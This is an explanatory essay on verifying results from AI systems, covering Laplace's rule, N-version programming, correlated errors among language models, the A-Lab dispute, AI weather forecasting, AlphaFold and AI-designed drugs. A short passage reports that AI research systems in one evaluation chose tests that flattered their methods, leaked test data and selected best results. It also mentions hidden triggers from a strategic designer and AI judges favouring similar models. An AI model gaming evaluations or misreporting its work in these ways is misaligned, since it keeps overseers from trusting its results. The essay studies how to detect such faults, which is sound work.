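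When a company considers the eleventh design from an AI system whose first ten worked, it can use a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to methods of developing software. They assume that each design has the same chance of success, p, independently of the others, and start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes in n designs, each value of p gets a weight proportional to pⁿ. Averaging p with these weights gives the expected chance that the next design succeeds:

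∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 10 successes the chance is 11/12, or 92 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes, and reaching 99.9 percent takes 998. The chance that several new designs will all succeed is lower. For m of them, the same method gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a company with 10 successes behind it has only a 52 percent chance that the next 10 will all work.

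If the claim is about how long the amplifiers last, the company cannot count a design as a success until it has been in use for years. A company with good reasons to expect success from the start could claim a higher chance than Laplace's rule gives. But Littlewood and Strigini found that people often made strong claims for software development methods with little evidence.

### Which designs count as similar

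Laplace's rule assumes that the new design is comparable to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether success in building automatic landing systems would be evidence about fly-by-wire controls, which carry a pilot's commands to the aircraft electronically. The two products might be built by the same company with the same tools, but nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar they were, or how similar they needed to be.

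Let s be the probability that the new design is similar enough for the record to apply, and u its chance of success if it is not. Then

chance of success = s × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − s) × u

If s is 80 percent and u is 50 percent, the new design has an 83 percent chance after 10 past successes and a 90 percent chance after 998. No number of further successes would raise it above 90 percent. To raise the chance further, the company needs evidence that the new design is similar, or a test of the new design itself.

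Engineers can keep s high by changing as little as possible from one product to the next, which Littlewood and Strigini recommend. An AI search often changes a lot from one design to the next. Two of the gravitational-wave detectors that the program Urania designed, for example, may have little in common except a high score. A company could restrict the search to designs close to those people have already tested, but it would lose some of the improvements that made the search worthwhile.

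Research on AlphaFold 3 shows how easily people can choose the wrong measure of similarity. The program's developers used two common thresholds to decide which test cases were new, one for the protein's sequence and one for the small molecule's chemical structure. Škrinjar and colleagues found that these thresholds missed many cases in which a similar molecule sat in a similar pocket in the same way. Some of the "new" cases therefore resembled ones the program had been trained on, and it looked better at handling new cases than it was. The researchers could show this because they had thousands of structures to compare, whereas a chip company with ten designs would have too few for a similar check.

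### When an update resets the record

AI developers often replace their models, but replacing a model does not change the products it has already designed. The transmitter that Claude Opus 4.8 helped to design will work the same way after Anthropic replaces that model. The new model, however, will have no design record of its own. An update matters more when the AI runs inside the product, as in a driverless car, because the update changes the product itself.

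A newer version of a program may also be no better on unfamiliar cases. The program Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1, one of the four programs that Škrinjar and colleagues tested. They found no clear improvement on such cases. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* compares Boltz-2 with AlphaFold 3 and its predecessor, AlphaFold-Multimer, on proteins attached to short chains of amino acids. Boltz-2 was the most accurate on a set of structures that overlapped with its training data. On unfamiliar structures, the accuracy of all three fell to similar levels, with Boltz-2 slightly behind. Developers who reuse an old test may therefore see a higher score only because the answers have since entered the training data.

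In conventional engineering, engineers build trust by improving one weak part at a time and keeping each new version in service long enough to show that it works. Littlewood and Strigini think this can be convincing if the parts interact in simple ways. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that cannot bear it, and in some large programs each repair eventually became as likely to do harm as good. Retraining a neural network usually changes many of its weights at once, so engineers can seldom identify a part that the update did not change.

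Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, present a cautious Bayesian method for cases in which people believe the replacement is better. A simple bound shows how much such a belief can contribute. If a is the engineers' confidence that the old version meets a safety target, and b is their confidence that the new one is no worse, then

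confidence that the new version meets the target ≥ a + b − 1

If a is 99 percent and b is 90 percent, they can be at least 89 percent confident in the new version. Further use of the old version can raise a but not b.

After an update, a system should have to establish a new record for any behaviour that might have changed, unless someone can show that the behaviour is the same. A car's driving record can still apply after a correction to the passenger display if the display runs on a separate computer. It can also apply after a complete rewrite of the driving software if engineers prove that the new code always responds as the old code did. A retrained driving network needs new tests, although its predecessor's record is a reason to expect it to do well in them.

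Medical regulators have had to turn this principle into rules. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for frequently retrained software, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, manufacturers describe their intended changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. They can then make those changes without a new application if the updated device passes the tests in the plan.

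For example, the maker of a retinal system might get approval to retrain it on more pictures from the cameras it already works with. Support for another type of camera would need its own place in the plan or a new application. Approving changes in advance saves time, but the tests cover only the problems the manufacturer and the FDA thought of beforehand, so a retrained version could pass them all and still do worse on a rare eye disease. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by running the old and new versions on the same large set of scans and asking doctors to examine those on which they disagree. This comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, but the update would not have introduced them.

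## What independent replication adds

An independent replication tests a result again with people, equipment and methods that do not share the original's likely sources of error. Two laboratories can make the same mistake, as can two versions of a retinal system, so their agreement does not prove that a claim is true. Few replications are independent in every respect, so it helps to ask which errors a particular one could have exposed.

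### Three ways to repeat a result

Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI-designed amplifier turns 30 percent of the power it draws into a radio signal. Another group could reanalyse the laboratory's readings, have new chips made and measure them, or test the claim by a different method.

| Type of repeat | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the analysis | Slips in calculation, software bugs, readings wrongly left out, a mistaken interpretation | A faulty power meter, an unusually good chip |
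| Remaking the product | An unusually good chip, a step missing from the recipe | A flaw in a measuring method that both groups use |
| Testing the claim by another method | A flaw in the original measuring method | A recipe that nobody else can follow, if the group tests the original chip |

A second group could check the amplifier's efficiency by measuring heat. Power that does not leave the chip as radio waves has to leave as heat, so an efficiency of 30 percent means that 70 percent of the power becomes heat. If the second group found that 80 percent became heat, the first group's power meter probably read too high. Measuring heat can also mislead, because radio waves that leak out sideways get counted as useful signal. A power meter on the output would not count that leak, so the two methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

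All three types of repeat examine only behaviour that somebody chose to measure, so none is likely to find a trigger that a strategic designer has hidden.

### How a shared cause of error weakens a second test

Suppose two laboratories each wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false claims they test. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false claim 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time.

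Now suppose that in 2 percent of cases something misleads both of them, such as a contaminated chemical from a supplier they share. Each laboratory still makes errors 5 percent of the time overall. Let e be that overall error rate, c the share of cases in which the shared cause misleads both, and q each laboratory's error rate in the remaining cases. Then

q = (e − c)/(1 − c)

chance that both are wrong = c + (1 − c) × q²

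Here q is about 3.1 percent. Both laboratories are wrong about 2.1 percent of the time, more than eight times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Adding more laboratories that use the same supplier hardly helps. If their errors were independent, three laboratories would all confirm only one in 8,000 false claims. Because they share a supplier, they will all confirm at least 2 percent of false claims, however many laboratories take part. A third laboratory that bought its chemicals elsewhere, and so had a separate 5 percent chance of error, would reduce that share to about 0.1 percent.

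A common-cause error is one mistake that makes several apparently separate checks fail together. The calculation is easy once c is known, but people usually have to guess c, and they tend to assume that separate teams make separate mistakes. Two software engineers tested that assumption in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Engineers have used pairs of separately written programs to control wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

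Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million new cases and compared its answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

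Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests.

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
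| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Programs written by students at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 71 times, and on each of those tests two programs from California also failed.

Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. The counts in the table imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37. This is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

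Knight and Leveson studied one small problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers must allow for common errors when they claim a level of reliability for N-version programming, not that the method is useless.

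### Why hard cases make separate teams fail together

The shared faults did not come from copying or, as far as Knight and Leveson could tell, from the specification. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. In another, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were difficult.

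In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a formula that shows why this matters. Let d be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the teams who might attempt the problem whose programs would fail on it. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over all inputs,

chance that both fail = (average of d)² + variance of d

Assuming that teams fail independently leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard enough that half of all teams would fail on each one, and one team in 1,000 would fail on each of the others. The average team then fails on 0.6 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two teams would fail together on about 0.004 percent of inputs. In this example they fail together on 0.25 percent, about 70 times as often,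 and nearly all of these shared failures are on the hard inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula in 1989 to teams that use different methods. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between how hard an input is for one method and how hard it is for the other. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the teams fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

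This is the best argument for testing a claim by another method instead of having another team repeat the same test. If an amplifier with an unusual layout leaks radio waves in a direction that standard test equipment doesn't measure, every laboratory using that equipment will miss the leak. To make a replication useful, researchers should therefore first work out what the original test was likely to miss. Hardware designers already do something like this. According to Knight and Leveson, they look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to make such failures less likely.

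### Whether AI systems can check one another

AI has revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made them easy to write. Asking one model for all the versions adds less assurance than it seems to. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes errors that a model repeats when asked the same question several times, so agreement among its answers doesn't confirm that they are correct.

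Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

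The 60 percent agreement rate applies only when both models are wrong, so the risk also depends on how often that happens. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and the second is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 5 percent of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 3 percent. If their errors were independent and each model chose at random among three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 percent. A company that assumed the errors were independent and accepted every answer on which the models agreed would accept about ten times as many errors as it expected.

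*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. According to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes*, the the second finding came from an analysis of more than 130 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but if the remaining mistakes are concentrated on the same hard questions, a second model will be least useful on those questions, which are the ones people most need it for.

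AI systems can still do much of the checking, as long as something else decides whether the result is right. For example, Claude Code ran many of the checks on the Riemann proof, but several separate proof checkers determined whether it passed. For the amplifier, an AI agent could plan a test and operate the instruments, but if it also interpreted the readings, its mistakes could affect every sample.

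### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite as a warning, shows how this can happen. Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder led the team that developed it at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, with researchers from Google DeepMind. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the first results in *Nature* in November 2023, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World (2024), they reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it had attempted.

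A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them and directed X-rays at the product. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. A program then adjusted a model of the crystal until the calculated peaks matched the measured ones as closely as possible. A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if the analysis showed that more than half of the product was the target compound.

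According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the program that adjusted the models on eight X-ray patterns, all from samples of a single compound of lithium, manganese and oxygen. They rewarded the program for reaching a close match in few steps. The same program then helped to judge dozens of very different materials. A weakness in the analysis could therefore have affected all 41 successes, so they were not independent pieces of evidence.

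Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after the A-Lab paper appeared, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a full reanalysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. It found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 samples that A-Lab had classed as full successes.

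| Problem | Samples affected (out of 36) |
|---|---|
| The model matched the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| There was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The material was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerned the order of atoms in a crystal. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. A-Lab was supposed to make an ordered version, which would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees in the diffraction pattern. The measured pattern lacks this peak, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a disordered mixture of a kind that chemists had studied for years. Five other materials were related to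 Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues repeated the analysis, which was difficult because they had to recover the measurements from published graphs and did not know the instrument settings. They therefore did not claim that their own interpretations were definitive. Their argument is convincing for the magnesium compound, where an expected peak is missing. It is less conclusive for one of the pigments, which contains tin and antimony, because X-rays barely distinguish those two elements and the ordered and disordered versions give almost identical patterns. Better X-ray data might not settle that case, but another kind of measurement could.

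Ceder replied in December 2023 with more data and argued that it confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. Chemistry World quotes Ceder as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but Ceder said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it does not show that the materials were new.

The correction came more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and analysed the X-ray patterns again by hand. They confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 identifications and found the other four inconclusive.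 Reviewers checked the new analysis.

The two sides now agree that the materials were not necessarily new, but their analyses still differ on how many A-Lab identified correctly. This may be partly because they disagree about whether a disordered version counts as the compound A-Lab set out to make. Both sides relied on the same X-ray measurements, so neither analysis could have revealed a problem with the samples or the instrument. Another laboratory could have found such a problem by making some of the compounds itself and examining them with a different method.

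### Koskinen and Peters on trust

Palgrave could challenge Ceder's team, and the team eventually published a correction. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on having people who can answer for its results in this way. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the fact that no scientist can check everything their colleagues do. A biologist may lack the training to check a statistician's work, and so has to trust the statistician to be careful and honest. Philosophers often distinguish this trust from mere reliance, such as a climber's reliance on a rope, because only trust can be betrayed.

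Scientists also rely on instruments they do not understand. Koskinen thinks this is acceptable if somebody else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it, just as people who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers. But nobody, including the developers, fully understands some AI systems. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility for how these systems work, so the chain of trust breaks. On this view, Durán and Formanek's indicators of reliability describe how scientists use such systems but do not identify anyone scientists can trust.

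Uwe Peters replies that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters, 2024) includes among its examples a parent who has to pay for damage caused by a three-year-old. The parent is responsible despite not knowing everything that happened in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for their own research. Peters thinks science copes with this through training, shared standards and outside checks, which people could also apply to AI. Koskinen's condition could even give companies an excuse to deny responsibility for systems they chose to build and sell.

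Peters is right that responsibility does not require complete understanding. Otherwise no doctor could have taken responsibility for prescribing aspirin before 1971. But the example of the parent is weaker than it looks, because a parent who pays for a broken window gives the neighbours no reason to think the child won't break another. Similarly, a company can accept liability for an amplifier even if it cannot assure anyone that it will work. That assurance has to come from outside checks, and Peters accepts that the checks on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists.

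Replication can provide some of what Koskinen thinks is missing. Even if nobody can explain why the amplifier's layout works, the staff of a second laboratory can explain how they measured its efficiency and answer for any mistakes. Replication no longer provides this if they also rely on an AI system that nobody understands to interpret the results, particularly if the first laboratory used the same system.

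### What a replicator needs

A second laboratory learns most by testing both the original samples and new ones. If the original amplifier works there but newly made ones do not, the recipe is probably incomplete or the original was unusually good. If the original fails too, the first measurement was probably wrong, or the amplifier has deteriorated since. The replicators should choose the samples themselves where possible, because a supplier might send only the best.

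The recipe has to include details that seem unimportant. According to Szymanski and colleagues, A-Lab made a calcium iron phosphate with a 75 percent yield from one set of ingredients, but failed with another set that differed only in the type of ammonium phosphate. This compound was the only full success in which Leeman and colleagues found none of their four problems. The magnesium and nickel sample needed a person to grind the powder by hand and heat it again. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) worry that as robots take over such work, young scientists may not develop the practical skill to notice when an automated result looks wrong.

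Replicators also need the raw data and instrument settings. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct measurements from graphs, as the critics of A-Lab did.

If an AI system did the research, replicators also need records of what it did. Mo describes an evaluation of two AI systems that carry out research and write papers. The evaluators found that the systems could choose tests that made their methods look good, let test data leak into training, or select the best results after seeing them all. These faults are easy to miss in the finished paper, so the evaluators needed the code and logs to find them. The records should also include the instructions, the exact version of the model, its settings and any random seeds. A company may change a model without telling its users, so a replicator may not be able to run the same one again.

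Someone can measure an amplifier without these records, but the records show how many designs the system tried and rejected, and so how likely the chosen design was to have done well by chance.

Replication also takes laboratory time and money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of producing new hypotheses to approach zero while physical tests remain expensive. If they are right, laboratories will be able to replicate only a small share of AI results, and it would make sense to start with those that could do the most harm if wrong.

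Finally, replicators must be free to publish a failure. Suppose 20 laboratories test a false claim, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly confirming it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If suppliers can stop the others from publishing, readers may see one successful replication and no failures. A failed replication can be a mistake, so the original team should be able to examine the data and reply, but not prevent publication.

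## How long verification has taken in practice

People have taken anywhere from a day to more than ten years to check the results of AI systems, depending mostly on what they could compare a result with and how soon. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather a few days later, so no supplier can suppress a failed one, but checking a medicine for a slow lung disease takes longer.

### Weather forecasts from a neural network

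A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate, called an analysis, of the present state of the whole atmosphere. A supercomputer then uses the equations of physics to calculate what will happen next. An AI forecasting model starts from the same kind of analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather.

Such models became competitive in 2022. Nvidia and its partners released FourCastNet in February, Huawei released Pangu-Weather in November, and Google DeepMind released GraphCast in December. DeepMind's researchers found GraphCast more accurate than the leading physics model on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Lang and Magnusson confirm in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that these systems matched or beat physics-based models when each produced a single forecast.

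The researchers could quickly show that GraphCast beat a physics model because they had an archive of past weather. They trained the network on some years and scored thousands of its forecasts for other years, without waiting for new weather. The archive came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that also runs the physics model.

ECMWF then built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the centre ran it four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts. By the time AIFS went into regular service on 25 February 2025, it had made about 2,000 live forecasts. Forecasts made six hours apart mostly cover the same storms, so these amounted to fewer than 2,000 independent tests. But they included every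 season, and ECMWF could score each one within about two weeks.

ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat the best physics models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, by up to 20 percent. AIFS also used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF kept the physics model running alongside AIFS, so forecasters can compare the two every day. But the comparison will not expose every error, because both models start from the same analysis and a mistake in it could make both forecasts wrong.

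### Weaknesses that average scores missed

Lang and Magnusson note that the early AI models tended to produce overly smooth maps. The usual training method causes this by penalising the square of each error. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, and nothing in the data indicates which. Forecasting 5 millimetres for both gives a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50 whichever town is hit. Forecasting 10 for one town and none for the other gives an error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, which averages 100. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, even though it is certain to be wrong for both towns.

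One solution is to produce many different forecasts and score them together. For one place, a common score is

average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |one forecast − another|

where lower is better. If half the forecasts for a town give 10 millimetres and half give none, the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If they all give 5 millimetres, it is 5. ECMWF trained a version of AIFS with a score of this kind and put it into service on 1 July 2025. It makes 51 slightly different forecasts, by ECMWF's account, to show the range of weather that might follow. ECMWF again found gains of up to 20 percent on many measures, but the new system works on a coarser grid than the physics model, with points about 30 kilometres apart instead of 9.

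Other problems became clear only once the model was in use. In August 2025 ECMWF released a new version of the single-forecast model to correct a problem with precipitation. ECMWF said in its newsletter that it could only now begin to learn from forecasters how AIFS handles individual weather events.

Forecasts of the rarest events are the hardest to test. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet on data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on some category 5 cyclones. It greatly underestimated their strength. The network did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere. Sixteen months of live forecasts provide little evidence about how well a model predicts a kind of storm that comes once in a century, even though anyone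 could score such a forecast within days.

ECMWF launched its own AI forecasting service just over two years after the first clearly competitive AI models appeared, and it has kept developing both AI and physics-based models. In 2026 it announced that a second version of AIFS, its AI system, would go live together with an upgrade to the physics model. The new AIFS would include ECMWF's first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover.

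### AlphaFold and the blind tests of protein structure

Biologists can also check their predictions of protein shapes against measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and measuring the folded shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has used such measurements to test prediction methods every two years. The organisers collect shapes that laboratories have measured but not published, or expect to measure soon. Entrants receive only the sequence of amino acids, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured shapes.

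The main score is the average of four percentages:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström of their measured position. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. The other three percentages use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. A prediction with 70 percent of its amino acids within one ångström, 90 percent within two, 98 percent within four and all of them within eight would score 89.5. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

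DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction, in 2018. It predicted 24 of the 43 hardest structures to a good standard, while the next best method predicted 14. In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 over all the structures and 87 on the hardest ones.

The results were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. The biologist Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, checked this with a protein whose shape Lupas's laboratory had spent ten years failing to work out from its X-ray measurements. Nobody knew the structure, so DeepMind could not have copied it. AlphaFold's prediction fitted the measurements, and with its help the laboratory solved the structure in half an hour.

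Entrants in the 2020 protein structure prediction contest made their predictions in the spring and summer, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November. In July 2021 DeepMind released its program, AlphaFold, and more than 350,000 predicted structures, which biologists began to use at once. They could rely on AlphaFold so soon because laboratories had already spent years measuring protein structures and the contest had been running for 26 years.

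Later comparisons showed where a high average score could mislead. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 maps of electron density, the direct product of X-ray measurements. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56, while the structures that laboratories had published averaged 0.86. About a tenth of the parts AlphaFold had marked as most certain contained substantial errors. Terwilliger's team recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses, which can speed up an experiment but not replace it. AlphaFold 3 is also less accurate on molecules that sit in a protein in unfamiliar ways.

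### Proteins that OpenAI's models designed

When an AI system designs a new protein, somebody has to make it and find out what it does, because no laboratory already has unpublished results to check the design against.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published results for proteins that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, had designed by reasoning and writing code. The designs were minibinders, very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on a larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five target proteins. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*.

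This average covers large differences between the targets. According to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the successful designs bound to the immune protein IL-17A but only one bound to TrkA, which responds to a nerve growth factor. At a success rate of 10.9 percent, a laboratory that wants a 95 percent chance of at least one binder has to make

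ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.109) ≈ 26 designs

If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate for TrkA was about 1.6 percent, and the same calculation gives 190.

A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), notes that RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, achieved 19 percent in its original paper. That paper used a partly different set of targets, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Specialised models also contributed to GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent by supplying the amino acid sequences and choosing which designs to test.

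In another experiment, the models redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that bind to their targets. Of 182 new sequences for nanobodies, a small type of antibody, 128 (70 percent) bound to their targets. Starting from a working antibody evidently made success much more likely.

A laboratory can run a binding test on hundreds of proteins at once and usually have the results within weeks. But a useful medicine must also avoid binding to other proteins, stay intact in the body, have the intended effect and be safe. OpenAI's designs have not yet been tested for these properties.

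### How long drug trials usually take

The US FDA requires most new drugs to go through three phases of testing in people. Its public guide gives these typical figures.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, side effects | About 33% |
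| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common harms | 25 to 30% |

The FDA then aims to review a standard application within about a year of receiving it. Companies also lose time between phases while they analyse data, raise money and find hospitals to take part. Before any of this they have to find a drug to test, and AI has shortened that stage the most.

### Rentosertib from target to patients

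Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the drug.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes software that combined measurements of patients' tissue with published research to rank proteins that might drive the disease. An enzyme called TNIK came first. To test whether such rankings were useful, the company had trained the software on data from before a certain date and checked whether it predicted the targets that drug companies became interested in afterwards. Weather researchers test their models on past weather in the same way, but drug companies' interest in a target is a much weaker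 check than recorded weather, because most of their drugs fail.

A second program generated molecules to block TNIK. The early ones bound TNIK well, but they barely dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team redesigned them. Finding the target and choosing a drug took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time at three to five years. Insilico was testing the drug in people about 30 months after the project began. Ren and colleagues report no serious safety concerns in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy volunteers.

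The next trial, phase 2a, took place at 22 sites in China between June 2023 and August 2024. Insilico's scientists describe it in *AI Meets IPF*, published on Springer Nature Communities. Of the 71 patients, 17 took a placebo and the rest took the drug at one of three dose levels for 12 weeks. The doctors measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath.

| Group | Patients | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
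|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

A gain of about 80 millilitres is enough for patients to benefit noticeably, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. But the intervals are wide, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference between the groups at 119 millilitres, with a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to about 240, so the trial falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. GEN's *Insilico plans pivotal trial for AI-based IPF candidate* reports that the other two doses did not produce a meaningful improvement, and the best of three groups often looks good by luck.

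The safety results are also hard to interpret. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in seven patients at the highest dose and three on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that the treatment caused none of the serious events at that dose. With so few patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. But judging case by case whether a drug caused harm failed to reveal the danger of encainide and flecainide before the CAST trial.

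### What happened to similar drugs

Other drugs for this disease show how much results can change between 12 weeks and a year. AJMC (2024) describes a 12-week phase 2 trial of nerandomilast, from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim, in 147 patients. Among those taking no other drug for the disease, nerandomilast seemed to have stopped the decline in lung capacity. The typical patient on it gained about 6 millilitres, while the typical patient on placebo lost 82.

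The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast followed 1,177 patients in 36 countries for 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025). Patients on the higher dose lost an average of 115 millilitres of lung capacity, compared with 184 on placebo. The drug slowed the disease but did not stop it, and the FDA approved it in October 2025.

In a phase 2 trial of pamrevlumab with 103 patients, lung function declined about 60 percent less on the drug than on placebo. In a phase 3 trial with 356 patients, whose results were announced in 2023, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

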